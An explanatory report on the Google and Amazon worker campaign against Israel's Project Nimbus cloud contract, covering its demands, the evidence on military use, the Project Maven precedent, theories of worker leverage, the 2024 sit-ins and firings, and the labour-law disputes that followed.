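# No Tech for Apartheid: its demands, strategy and theory of worker leverage

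## Project Nimbus and what the campaign demands

No Tech for Apartheid is a campaign by Google and Amazon employees and outside activist groups against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021 under which the two companies supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli state. The campaign wants both companies to cancel the contract, stop doing business with Israel's government and military, and protect Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff from harassment and retaliation. Neither company has dropped Nimbus. Campaign members cite Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch to support their use of the word "apartheid". They also accuse Israel of genocide, a charge Israel rejects, as OPB noted in *Google worker says the company is ‘silencing our voices’* (2024).

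Under a government cloud contract, ministries rent machines instead of owning them. A ministry keeps its files and databases in a company's data centres, runs its software there and pays for what it uses. It can also use ready-made tools, such as image recognition, that it would struggle to build itself. The Israeli government used an average of only 2% of its local computing capacity in 2018, according to the State Comptroller of Israel (2021).

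Nimbus began in 2019 under Israel's finance ministry. In April 2021 Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, won the tender ahead of Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. On 24 May the government said it had signed the deal (Scheer 2021, *Israel signs cloud services deal with Amazon, Google*, Reuters). The winners were to set up data centres in Israel so that state data would stay inside the country, with a first investment of 4 billion shekels, according to NDTV. The Government Procurement Administration's *Nimbus Tender* page divides the project into five layers: the rented computing, a common government policy on cloud use, help with moving old systems across, cost control, and a marketplace where ministries can buy other firms' software to run on Google's or Amazon's machines.

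It is less clear which AI services the contract includes. *Google Workers Revolt Over $1.2 Billion Contract With Israel* (Perrigo, 2024) cited Google documents suggesting that the services on offer can detect faces, sort images automatically and track objects. Neither company nor Israel had described the specific capabilities.

### How the campaign formed

The signing coincided with an Israeli bombing campaign in Gaza that killed more than 250 Palestinians. Employees who organised as Workers Against Project Nimbus gave their account in 2022, in Tech Workers Coalition's *Workers Against Project Nimbus Calling to Community*. One Palestinian employee recalled that staff could not express grief or solidarity that week without someone reporting them to Human Resources, and then they learned of the contract. Employees noticed one another on internal platforms through posts sharing articles, petitions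 and letters to management, and later moved their conversations elsewhere. In June 2021 they set up a joint Amazon-Google committee.

They also accused management of hiding the contract from staff until the last moment to avoid protest. Their evidence is that both companies normally celebrate deals of this size internally but did not celebrate this one. This evidence is fairly weak, and the Israeli finance ministry had told the press in April who won. But the lack of celebration suggests that executives knew the deal would be unpopular with part of the workforce.

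On 12 October 2021 the workers published an open letter in *The Guardian*, anonymously because they feared retaliation. Sokol (2021), in *‘Will target Palestinians’*, counted 90 signers at Google and 300 at Amazon. The next day more than 40 organisations launched the public campaign. The title of their release, Fight for the Future's *40+ Organizations Join 500+ Tech Workers*, put the number of workers at more than 500. Two of the organisations, the Muslim-led MPower Change and the Jewish-led Jewish Voice for Peace, still supplied the organisers working with employees in 2024, according to Haskins (2024), in *Google Workers Protest Cloud Contract With Israel’s Government*. Common Dreams (2021) also listed the Adalah Justice Project and the American Friends Service Committee among the founders.

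The outside groups brought press contacts, lawyers who explained to employees what they could safely say, and almost 40,000 people who petitioned the companies' executives. People in these groups could also speak under their own names because they had no jobs at Google or Amazon to lose. The core group of organisers inside the companies was small. In April 2024, campaign members told Perrigo that about 40 Google employees were closely involved and hundreds more were sympathetic.

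### The demands and how they changed

In October 2021 the employees and the outside groups made slightly different demands. The employees' letter called on the companies to leave Nimbus and cut all ties with the Israeli military, as The Media Line's *Google, Amazon Employees Call to Cancel Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* reported. The groups wanted an end to all ties with "Israeli apartheid", which one of their allies, Rethinking Foreign Policy (2021), spelled out as a call to "stop doing business with Israel's apartheid government". A company could have met the employees' demands and still hosted the health ministry's records, but that would not have satisfied the groups.

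During the war in Gaza, the employees took up the wider demand. In *Workers Call on Google Leadership to Drop Nimbus*, a letter of 18 October 2023, Google workers told the company to cancel Nimbus and "immediately cease doing business with the Israeli apartheid government and military". No Tech for Apartheid used the same phrase in *No Tech For Genocide Day of Action*, its call for the protests of 16 April 2024.

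The other demands changed more. In September 2022, hundreds of people protested in four cities. Waging Nonviolence's *Tech workers demand Google and Amazon end contract that fuels Israeli apartheid* summarises the demands that organisers had sent to Google's executives, so the wording for that month is second-hand.

| Demand | Oct 2021 | Sept 2022 | Oct 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel Nimbus | yes | yes | yes | yes |
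| End work with the Israeli military | yes | future defence contracts only | yes | yes |
| End business with the whole Israeli government | outside groups | – | yes | yes |
| Refuse future defence contracts with anyone | – | yes | – | – |
| Fund relief for Palestinians | – | yes | – | – |
| Affirm human rights principles | – | yes | – | – |
| Publicly condemn "genocide" in Gaza | – | – | yes | – |
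| Protect workers who speak out | – | yes | – | yes |
| Stop harassment of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff | – | – | – | yes |
| Address workers' health and safety | – | – | – | yes |

The 2022 demand on defence contracts was the most ambitious of these, since it would have covered the Pentagon as well as Israel. By April 2024 the campaign's list no longer included it or the relief fund, though the demand on defence contracts survived among allies. Tech Workers Coalition's *No Tech for Apartheid*, a call to action from November 2023, urged tech workers everywhere to demand that their employers end "any defense contracts".

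The additions concern working conditions at Google. In November 2023 Muslim, Palestinian and Arab employees published an open letter condemning "hate, abuse and retaliation" at the company, as Shanklin (2023) reported in *Google workers allege the company has a double standard on Israel-Palestine*. Five months later the campaign used those words in its own demands, along with a new demand that described Nimbus as a health and safety problem for the people who work on it.

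Three employees whom Google fired after the April sit-ins soon restated the list in *Google Fired Us for Protesting Its Complicity in the War on Gaza* (Khatami, Montes and Sim, 2024). They made retaliation and doxxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them to abuse) a separate fourth demand and otherwise changed little. According to the Wisconsin Muslim Journal, the campaign then also demanded the reinstatement of 50 fired workers. In September 2025 the No Tech for Apartheid home page still cited figures from 2020 and 2021, so the lists of spring 2024 are a better guide to what the workers want.

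### What it would take to meet them

The campaign's petition page names the chief executives of Amazon, AWS, Google and Google Cloud, who could cancel Nimbus. Each company can decide only for itself, so the campaign could win at one and lose at the other. A cancellation would be easy to recognise, but the contract reportedly forbids the companies to withdraw under public pressure. Workers objected because they expected Israel to use the technology to run an identity system that determines where Palestinians may go, and to store camera footage, checkpoint photographs and biometric data.

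They also objected to one customer, the Israel Land Authority, which they accuse of expanding Jewish settlements while confining Palestinian communities. This matters for the wider demand because the Land Authority is a civilian body, so Google's usual defence, that Nimbus serves civilian ministries, does not answer the objection even if it is entirely true. The same executives could grant the wider demand, but it would be a larger concession, because they would have to turn away schools and hospitals along with the army. Some military use of Google's products could continue even then. Perrigo cited a *New York Times* report that Israeli soldiers identified suspects at checkpoints with the face recognition in Google Photos, a free consumer product that needs no government contract.

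Google's management and human resources department could act on harassment and retaliation immediately, without changing Nimbus. It would be hard to tell when they had done enough, because the campaign's text proposes no new policy or independent body to hear complaints, and the two sides disagree about what counts as retaliation. Alba and Love (2024) reported that Google had fired 28 employees over the April protests. The company treated the dismissals as discipline for disruption, while the campaign treated them as punishment for speech. Whether Google has reinstated the 50 workers would be much easier to verify.

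The third demand concerns health and safety. The campaign said several workers had quit because of the mental strain of working for a company they believed was enabling genocide. The usual human resources remedies would not help much. Khatami and colleagues describe co-workers who took leave or asked for other projects, and call these "feeble attempts" to get away from military contracts. If Nimbus itself is the hazard, only cancelling it removes the hazard, so the third demand amounts to the first. But the wording presents a foreign contract as a working condition, and employees can more easily claim a say in their working conditions.

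### The evidence on military use

Google told TIME in April 2024 that Nimbus was for ministries "such as finance, healthcare, transportation, and education", and that its work was not meant for "highly sensitive or classified military workloads" connected with weapons or intelligence. Taken literally, this leaves room for a good deal of military work. It also describes the contract's intended use rather than how customers actually use it. By 1 May, when Google answered questions for The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024), its statement no longer listed the civilian ministries. Amazon has mostly declined to discuss the contract.

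The Israeli government never hid the military's role in Nimbus. In 2021 the finance ministry announced that the project would serve "the government, the defense establishment and others". The Procurement Administration lists the defence ministry and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) among its partners on the project. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has described Nimbus as a request for proposals from the finance ministry. That description is accurate but incomplete, and KQED printed the Procurement Administration's longer list of partners beside it.

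TIME's *Google Contract Shows Deal With Israel Defense Ministry* describes a draft contract from March 2024, which is the most specific evidence about Google. By then Israel's defense ministry had a "landing zone" in Google Cloud, a secure entry point through which it could store data and use AI services. The ministry wanted Google's consultants to help give "multiple units" access, for more than $1 million after a 15% discount under the Nimbus framework. Neither side had signed the copy TIME saw, though a Google employee had written on it that it would be signed offline because it was "an Israel/Nimbus deal". The draft did not specify any military application, and TIME found no evidence that the army used Google Cloud to choose targets.

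Arms manufacturers may also be customers. The Intercept found two state-owned weapons firms, Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries, on a list of bodies that must use Google or Amazon for any cloud services they buy, unless two government committees grant an exemption. The tender document does not show what they buy. Rafael announced in 2023 that it was moving some "unclassified" work to AWS. In January 2025 The Jerusalem Post relayed a *Washington Post* report, based on internal documents, that a Google employee had expedited the defence ministry's requests for more access to AI after the war began.

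The defence ministry is a customer, so Google's list of civilian ministries was misleading about who uses Nimbus. The campaign's stronger claim, that the contract powers killing in Gaza, is an inference. Workers gave Perrigo three grounds for it: the finance ministry's statement, the tools that Google Cloud normally includes, and Google's apparent inability to see what a government does on its servers. One of those tools, AutoML, lets a customer train a model on its own data, and three workers pointed out that Israel could use it to build a surveillance or targeting system. There was no evidence that Israel had done so, or that anyone had used Google's or Amazon's technology to kill civilians. The software engineer Rachel Westrick argued that if Google has no oversight, "then the Israeli military will use it for violent means". That fear is reasonable, but it is not evidence of how the army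 uses Google Cloud.

In November 2026, leaked documents described some of what the workers had feared, this time at Amazon. *The Guardian* reported that an IDF department, Rolling Stone, had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an AWS data centre near Tel Aviv in early 2024. The upload was meant to let the department use Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, for a face recognition project. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, the army also moved large amounts of intelligence material to Amazon. Some of the pictures came from checkpoints in Gaza, and storing checkpoint photographs on company servers is very close to what the Nimbus workers had predicted in 2022.

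ynet's *יוצרי הסרט נז"א* (2026) pointed out that *The Guardian* did not publish the documents themselves. Accounts differ on what happened after the upload. The Jerusalem Post wrote that the army reportedly used Rekognition to look for hostages and suspected militants, while BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, summarising *Haaretz*, considered it unclear whether the system ever became operational. The documents also do not establish that a Rekognition match led to any particular arrest, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*. The Jerusalem Post's account does not mention Nimbus, though the IDF is a Nimbus customer and the connection is likely. The IDF declined to comment on services related to operational needs.

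AWS replied in its defence that it had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud, but in saying so it conceded the workers' third point. A company that cannot see its customers' work cannot vouch for it, and Google's acceptable use policy, which forbids violence, is hard to enforce under the same limitation.

Within days, Amazon Worker Intifada, a group of current and former Amazon employees, published a petition. *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition* (Saunders, 2026) lists its demands: that Amazon stop selling face recognition to Israel, investigate how customers including the Israeli government use Rekognition, and leave alone any worker who discusses the matter on company platforms. At the time, 248 workers had signed. The first demand is much narrower than cancelling Nimbus, and Amazon has done something similar before, suspending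 police use of Rekognition in 2020 and extending the suspension indefinitely in 2021.

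## The 2018 fight over Project Maven and the theory of worker leverage

The campaign's confidence comes largely from a dispute that Google workers won three years before Nimbus. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google joined it in September 2017, thousands of employees objected, and in June 2018 the company announced it would not renew the contract. Gabriel Schubiner, a Google engineer and campaign organiser, said in *No Tech for Apartheid*, a September 2022 Democracy Now! interview, that Maven "really set the tone for how strong tech organizing can be".

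### How Google came to drop Maven

Google tried to keep the contract quiet. The Intercept (2018) reported that it worked through another contractor, ECS Federal. But some employees knew from the start and took their objections to Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, and to the company's human resources and ethics compliance teams. Those teams dismissed the concerns, according to an organiser who spoke to the writer Ben Tarnoff under the pseudonym Kim. In early 2018 the objectors gave up on official channels. They described the project in a post on Google's internal social network, then helped write an open letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract.

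About 100 people signed on the first night and 1,000 within a day. At a company meeting that day, a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid this kind of work asked what voice employees had apart from the question session. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, replied that asking the question was her voice, and that very few companies would allow it. Kim thought this was true but tone-deaf. Another five or six hundred people signed that day.

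Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the contract to the public in March, and in April someone leaked the letter to *The New York Times*. Published counts of the signers differ because people kept signing. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) counted more than 3,100 on 4 April, including dozens of senior engineers, and is probably the source of the common figure of 3,000. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) gives 4,000. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019) reports that the letter eventually drew nearly 5,000 signatures, which is the best figure for the total. That was roughly one in twenty of Google's employees.

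The number of resignations is less certain. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) relayed the first reports in mid-May, and The Intercept put the number at about a dozen by the end of the month. Tarnoff wrote of "dozens", which may include people who left later.

Management held more meetings, including three that anyone in the company could join, and told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. But The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes internal emails in which a Google sales executive valued the whole deal at $25–30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months, and expected the budget to grow to $250 million a year. The emails also linked Maven to the Pentagon's plans for a cloud contract, apparently JEDI, worth $10 billion over ten years. Kim said that exposing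 management's "lies" did as much damage as anything else the organisers did.

Some engineers did more than sign. To compete for secure government work, Google needed an "air gap", a physical separation between the machines holding government data and its other machines. Boag and colleagues write that nine influential engineers refused to build it, and that without it Google would have been at a serious disadvantage against Amazon and Microsoft in bidding for defence contracts. Schubiner recalls that engineers close to Maven "threatened work stoppage", which may refer to the same group.

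On 1 June 2018 Greene told Google Cloud staff that there would be no further contract. The letter had asked Google to cancel the existing contract, but Google let it run until it expired in March 2019. The announcement still surprised the organisers, some of whom had begun to lose heart.

A week later Google published its AI Principles, in which it pledged not to pursue weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, or technologies that are likely to cause overall harm or whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. It said it would continue to work with the military in areas including cybersecurity, training and recruitment. Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025 and has since agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

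Maven continued after Google's workers withdrew their labour, and Google kept renting computers to it. In March 2019 The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Google executive Kent Walker said that another technology company would take over the work and run part of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers.

### Why the workers think they can win

In their 2022 account for Tech Workers Coalition, the Nimbus organisers describe themselves as "the very people that make our companies run". They believe that building and selling the technology gives them "tremendous power" over how their employers use it. Workers whom Google fired after the April 2024 sit-ins were blunter, writing in The Nation (2024) that they believed in "collective worker-led disruption of labor in the workplace".

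Engineers can have this power without going on strike. Tarnoff, in *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement*, points out that they are expensive to hire and train and can usually find another job. Managers therefore fear bad morale, because unhappy engineers work less well, leave, or put off potential recruits. The signers of the Maven letter appealed to this fear when they warned that the contract would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent" (quoted in ZNetwork, 2018). The Nimbus organisers extended the argument to future employees by working with students who refused jobs at Google and Amazon.

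Employees also know things that outsiders do not. Without the leaked emails, the public would have had little reason to doubt the $9 million figure.

The organisers believe management understands this. Schubiner told Emerging Tech Brew (2022) that Google's response to organising is "largely to protect military contracts", because the company knows how strongly its workers oppose them. The secrecy around Maven fits this view, but concern about press coverage could also explain it. Google's executives worried about the press in the published emails, where Fei-Fei Li, then head scientist at Google Cloud, called the contract "red meat to the media".

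Google may also have been unusually easy to pressure. Waging Nonviolence's *Lessons on workplace activism from winning campaigns at Google* attributes part of the workers' success to the company's idealistic image, summed up in the motto "Don't be evil", which made it more vulnerable to criticism. Kowitt described Amazon as open and unapologetic about its military work, so organizers targeting both companies cannot assume that what embarrassed Google will embarrass Amazon.

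The Nimbus workers also look to older campaigns. In the 1970s, workers at Polaroid, the camera company, joined the call for a boycott of South Africa after discovering that Polaroid was helping the South African government produce apartheid identity documents. The parallel is close, since the Nimbus workers also expected their product to support an identification system that controls people's movement. Their other model is the dockworkers in Italy, South Africa and on the American West Coast who refused to unload Israeli cargo. The dockworkers had more immediate power, because a ship was stuck the same day they refused to unload it.

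### When a company gives in

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, explains the source of this power more exactly, using a definition of bargaining power from labour economics. A side's bargaining power depends on how much it can make the other side lose if they reach no deal, and on how well it can avoid or bear its own losses. An engineer with savings and other job offers has more of it than a colleague whose family depends on the next pay cheque, even if both do the same work.

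Belfield also uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between voice and exit. Workers use voice when they try to change an employer's conduct from inside, and exit when they quit. The two can reinforce each other, since managers have more reason to listen to workers they think might leave. But each resignation removes an opponent of the contract from the company.

Five factors then determine how much bargaining power workers have. Belfield thought that most of them favoured AI workers in 2020.

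| Factor | Belfield's assessment in 2020 | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Products and services | They need continuing maintenance, and companies that sell to the public are sensitive to public opinion | Workers |
| Structure of bargaining | Few tech workers have unions, and non-disclosure agreements limit what they can say | Employers |
| Technology of production | Companies depend on highly skilled staff and cannot operate with a skeleton crew | Workers |
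| Economic conditions | Demand for AI specialists exceeds supply, though supply is growing | Workers, for the time being |
| Commitment to collective action | In a small British survey, 16% of people in AI had left a company over products they thought harmful, against 5% of all tech workers | Workers |

He was unsure whether the shortage of talent would last, and a former Google engineer told Nolan that layoffs across the industry have since weakened the workers' position. The first factor also helps less against Nimbus than it appears to. Belfield contrasts Google, which needs the public to use its services, with the data company Palantir, which relies on large clients. Google's cloud business has much in common with Palantir's, although a scandal in that business can still hurt the rest of Google.

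Boag and colleagues criticise Belfield for lacking a convincing theory of why some campaigns succeed and others fail. The criticism is fair, because factors that apply to a whole industry cannot explain why the same company gives in over one contract and holds firm over another. A theory also needs to include how much the workers' demand would cost the company. Boag and colleagues take this idea from the labour organiser Jane McAlevey, who wrote that "High concession costs require high power." By this reasoning, a company concedes when it expects refusing to cost more than conceding.

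To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a contract will earn a company $30 million in profit, and dropping it would also lose the company $10 million in later deals. Conceding would then cost $40 million. If the company refuses, it expects 50 engineers to quit, at $400,000 each to replace, and another $10 million of damage to recruitment and reputation. Refusing would cost $30 million, so the company keeps the contract. If organisers convince management that 100 engineers will quit, the expected cost of refusing rises to $50 million and the company should give in. But if the contract is worth $300 million in profit, conceding would cost $310 million, and the threat of 100 resignations would be far too small to change the decision.

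Management weighs the losses it expects, so a credible threat can work before anyone has resigned. Management can reduce those losses by hiring replacements in advance, or dismiss organisers so that their colleagues see joining in as riskier. Dismissals can backfire, though, if they anger people who had not previously cared about the contract.

### Was it the workers who won?

Press coverage might explain the Maven decision as well as worker power does. Employees objected internally for months without result. Google gave in less than three months after journalists revealed the contract, and one day after The Intercept published the emails. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018), citing Gizmodo, reports that Greene said Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company. "Backlash"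 could mean the staff, the press or both. Pichai later played down the internal pressure ("We don't run the company by referendum") but said he had listened to the people who actually build AI.

The organisers can reply that much of the bad press came from employees, who wrote the letter and whose resignations made headlines. This is a good reply, but it changes the theory. If the campaign worked mainly through publicity, workers' leverage depends more on how much embarrassment a company will tolerate than on how hard its engineers are to replace. Other campaigns do little to settle the question, because tech workers have rarely tested what they could achieve by withholding their labour. Boag and colleagues classified 150 actions by tech workers over ethical issues up to 2021 and found 73 letters and petitions but only 11 protest strikes.

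The size of the contract is another possible explanation, since Google could easily do without $15 million. But executives were hoping for far more, and Google also dropped out of the bidding for JEDI in October 2018, so it eventually gave up more than Maven. Still, giving up hoped-for revenue is easier than breaking a signed contract. Google never had to break the Maven contract, whereas the campaign is asking it to end Nimbus early.

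### What happens when engineers stop working

A data centre keeps running for at least a while after its engineers walk out. Customers might not notice a strike for days or weeks, and by then managers could have moved other staff onto the most urgent repairs. Belfield answers that software needs continuing maintenance, so problems build up and a long refusal becomes powerful. But workers must then hold out for much longer than dockworkers do, and without a union's strike fund.

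Engineers have more immediate power over products that have not been built. The nine who refused to build the air gap did not need to shut anything down, because Google could not offer customers a security feature that nobody had made. Maven also required new work, in the form of software specifically for drone footage. Nimbus gives workers fewer chances to withhold new work, since much of what Israel buys is the standard cloud service that Google and Amazon sell to everyone. According to Walker's email, Maven's new contractor could likewise rent Google's servers like any other customer, even after Google's engineers had left the project.

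### Who should decide what governments buy?

Critics also question employees' right to interfere. They argue that elected governments decide what their armies need, and that a few thousand well-paid engineers have no mandate to overrule that decision and may not represent their colleagues. Google told Kowitt that its activists were a small but vocal group. During the Maven dispute, an opinion piece in *The New York Times* argued that Google should continue because the project served American national security. Kim said the piece "completely fell flat" inside Google, where many of the campaign's supporters came from regions that the American military had damaged.

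The workers' best reply is that refusing to build something does not stop a government from buying it. The Pentagon kept Maven and found another supplier. An elected government can decide what to buy, but its decision does not oblige any particular engineer to build it. The appeal to democracy is also weaker for Nimbus, because Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, whom the workers fear the technology will harm, cannot vote in Israeli elections.

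The workers' reply to critics, that the government can buy from a competitor, works only while refusal remains limited. Belfield suggests treating employees as "veto players" whose agreement military AI requires, along with that of management and government. Kim hoped for something similar. When colleagues objected that someone else would build Maven if Google did not, the organisers answered that refusal at one company would encourage workers at others to refuse too. If refusal spread to every large cloud provider, a government would have no other supplier, and the workers would need a better answer to their critics.

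## From petitions to sit-ins, 2021 to 2026

For more than two years the campaign relied mainly on publicity. The organisers hoped that their October 2021 letter in *The Guardian* would embarrass Google and Amazon by showing that some of the companies' staff opposed Nimbus. Anonymity protected the 390 signers, but it weakened the threat because readers could not tell whether they included anyone the companies would struggle to replace.

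The public petition to the companies' executives was much larger. Supporters had sent almost 40,000 messages by 2022 and nearly 75,000 by December 2023. But most senders did not work for Google or Amazon, and few can have controlled a large cloud account, so most had no labor or major business to withhold.

In July 2022 protesters disrupted an AWS conference in New York. Cloud companies use these events to win customers, so an interruption embarrasses them in front of potential buyers. In September workers and supporters gathered outside company offices in four cities for a day of action. Neither protest persuaded the companies to drop the contract.

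Ariel Koren, a marketing manager at Google and one of the campaign's best-known organisers, resigned shortly before the day of action. She said Google had told her to move to Brazil or lose her job because she had opposed Nimbus. Google denied retaliating, and the US labour board dismissed her complaint. Her resignation drew attention to the contract, but the campaign lost an experienced organiser inside the company.

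### Why the workers escalated

The Google employees who turned to disruption in 2024 said internal channels had failed. Khatami and colleagues list the channels they had tried: petitions, executives' office hours, company town halls, message boards and employee groups. They say managers evaded their concerns and censored messages supporting Palestinians. In November 2023 Pichai said he was "proud to be doing Project Nimbus". The next month hundreds of protesters, including Google workers, blocked traffic outside the company's San Francisco offices.

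A lawsuit by Skaf, a former employee, describes those channels in more detail. Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests* (2026) reprints a judge's summary of her allegations, which no court has yet tested at trial. Skaf had worked at Google since 2009. When the company won the Nimbus contract in 2021, she asked whether it complied with Google's AI Principles, and she says Google "informally flagged" her for asking, without an official reprimand.

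On 12 October 2023, five days after the Hamas attack on Israel, Google's internal moderators advised employees not to discuss events there and to post only in support of their colleagues. That December Skaf reported a post that read "Israel will prevail", but the moderators left it up, apparently because it was older than the new guidance. She then posted a Palestinian flag with the words "Palestine will prevail", and they removed it and temporarily banned her from the platform. In March 2024 a news site published her name, work location and internal profile picture. Skaf says Google did not respond when she complained about this and about harassment, and that talks about a transfer that might have led to promotion ended immediately.

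The difference in dates is a possible innocent explanation for the treatment of the two posts. Management may also have understood the objections to Nimbus and disagreed with them. But the October guidance discouraged employees from raising the subject at all, so they had good reason to think another internal petition would achieve little.

### The interruption and the sit-ins

On 4 March 2024 Eddie Hatfield, a Google Cloud software engineer, interrupted the head of Google's Israeli business at a technology conference in New York and shouted a refusal to build technology that would power genocide. A video of the protest went viral. Google fired Hatfield within days for disrupting a colleague's presentation at an event the company sponsored. Unlike the anonymous signers of 2021, Hatfield had protested openly, and the firing showed other employees that they could lose their jobs for doing so.

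Six weeks later, on 16 April, dozens of employees joined coordinated protests at Google offices. The two main sit-ins were in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, and Skaf's complaint also lists a protest in Seattle. In Sunnyvale, more than a dozen people went to the sixth floor, where Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, had his office. Legal Newsline, drawing on a judge's account, reported that the floor was unlocked, that Kurian was out, and that protesters taped a banner inside his window telling him to drop Nimbus, along with signs reading "end worker retaliation" and "no AI for military".

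Security staff told the protesters that they no longer had access to the building's offices and asked them to move to a common area on the fourth floor. About ten left at once. Five stayed and read out their demands on a livestream. At around 3:30 p.m. security told the five that Google had put them on administrative leave and that they had to leave by 5:30. They refused, and police arrested them at 7 p.m. Police also arrested four people who refused to leave the New York office, making nine arrests in all.

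The protesters had taken their demand to Kurian, who was one of the few people with the authority to cancel Google's part of Nimbus. By staying in his office, they also forced Google to either tolerate the occupation or have police remove its employees in front of an online audience.

### How many people Google fired

Google announced 28 dismissals that week, while the campaign's figure is about 50. Most of the difference arises because the campaign's figure includes a second round of firings. Khatami and colleagues counted 30 people fired the day after the protests and another 20 the following Monday. At the end of the month, Wiessner still reported Google's figure of 28 in *Ex-Google workers say firings for protesting Israel contract were illegal*, but that figure covers only the first round. About 50 is therefore the better estimate of the total, though it relies on fired workers' own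 reports because Google had not published a full count. The difference between 28 and 30 in the first round remains unexplained.

The two sides also disagree about who was fired. Google said that everyone it fired had been "directly involved in disruptive activity", while Khatami and colleagues say the company also fired bystanders. Police arrested only nine people, so at least 19 of the first 28 people fired had not stayed until the police came. They were not necessarily bystanders, since some protesters joined the occupation and left when security told them to. But their firing means that Google punished people for taking part, not only for refusing to leave.

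Google said it fired the workers because they had violated its code of conduct and other policies, HR Dive reported. Zelda Montes, whom police arrested at one of the sit-ins, told Reuters that the company was trying "to instill fear in employees". Google could have wanted both to keep protesters out of its executives' offices and to discourage further protests.

### What the law protects

On 29 April 2024 a group of the fired workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces American labour law in most private companies. They asked for their jobs back with lost pay, and for Google to state that it would respect workers' right to organise. The board's general counsel, who acts as a prosecutor, first decides whether a complaint has merit and tries to settle it. If settlement fails, the general counsel can take the case to an administrative judge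 and then to the five-member board.

US labor law protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", even without a union. This mainly covers efforts to improve their own pay and working conditions. The NLRB's *Protected Concerted Activity* describes a construction contractor that fired five employees after several of them complained in a YouTube video about hazardous conditions. The workers received full back pay in a settlement. A protest against a contract with a foreign government is harder to connect to working conditions, so the campaign's demands on harassment and health are legally important.

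In July 2026 the board's lawyers took a narrow view of this protection in a similar case at Microsoft. No Tech for Apartheid and Microsoft employees had launched a sister campaign, No Azure for Apartheid, in May 2024. Later that year Microsoft fired two employees who held a protest on its campus after security had told them to move it. In the NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026), the lawyers advised that the firings were lawful. They concluded that the protesters wanted to end Microsoft's ties with Israel, draw attention to Gaza and raise money for relief, and that none of this would improve their working conditions.

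The campaign's petition included a demand about employees' safety, but the protest invitation linked to it only indirectly. The lawyers also rejected an argument that the contracts could damage Microsoft's reputation, then its finances, and eventually its employees' pay, because they considered that connection too remote. Decker (2026) notes that the advice is not binding but indicates how the general counsel is likely to approach such cases.

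The Google workers have a better argument on this point, because harassment and workplace health were among the protest's own demands. Their case is weaker on how they protested. In 1939 the Supreme Court ruled that the board could not make a company rehire workers who had seized its buildings in a sit-down strike. Google's lawyers can argue that refusing to leave an executive's office is similar, though the protesters occupied much less space for much less time.

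The board has since made such cases harder for workers. On 23 September 2026 it returned to a "mixed-motive" standard for misconduct during otherwise protected activity, according to Littler's *NLRB Returns to Mixed-Motive Standard for Punishment of Employee Misconduct*. Under that standard, an employer can defend a dismissal by showing it would have fired the worker for the misconduct anyway.

The NLRB's docket, *Google, LLC* (2024), listed the complaint as open around April 2025 and showed only the original charge, though such dockets do not record every step. The complaint was still open when HR Dive checked in September 2025. Even if the workers eventually win, the delay has helped Google, because colleagues deciding whether to protest have seen the dismissals but no remedy.

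Some workers have made more progress in federal court under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids employers to punish people for opposing discrimination at work. It can therefore cover a protest about the harassment of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff, but it does not give employees a right to oppose Nimbus. Google argued that the sit-ins were not a reasonable way to object, given its interest in running a "harmonious and efficient operation". In September 2025 Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed some of the claims under state and local law but let the retaliation claim continue, because whether the conduct was reasonable depended on facts the court had not yet examined. In July 2026 a judge in New York also let part of Skaf's case go ahead. Neither judge ruled that the firings were illegal.

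### Did the sit-ins withhold labour?

The sit-ins put pressure on Google mainly through embarrassment, as the 2021 letter had tried to do, but with far more risk to the people involved. A factory sit-in can stop production because nobody else can run the machines while workers sit beside them. The Google protesters occupied an empty office and some open floor space, and nobody reported any interruption to the cloud service. They stopped doing their own jobs for a day, but there were too few of them for Google to depend on that day's work.

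Google then fired about 50 workers, losing their labour permanently but choosing when they left. Even at $400,000 each, replacing them would have cost $20 million, which is small beside a $1.2 billion contract shared by two companies. For the sit-ins to create the leverage the organisers describe, many more people would have had to follow the protesters, or the protesters would have had to refuse work that Google urgently needed.

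The organisers do not expect one action to win the dispute directly. They value each action partly because they hope it will persuade colleagues to join. Ahmed Shahrour, an organiser and Palestinian software engineer whom Amazon fired, told Saunders that new revelations and petitions might start a "chain reaction" of resistance inside the company. If each protest gains the campaign more people than it loses, a series of failed protests can still build towards a refusal that management cannot ignore.

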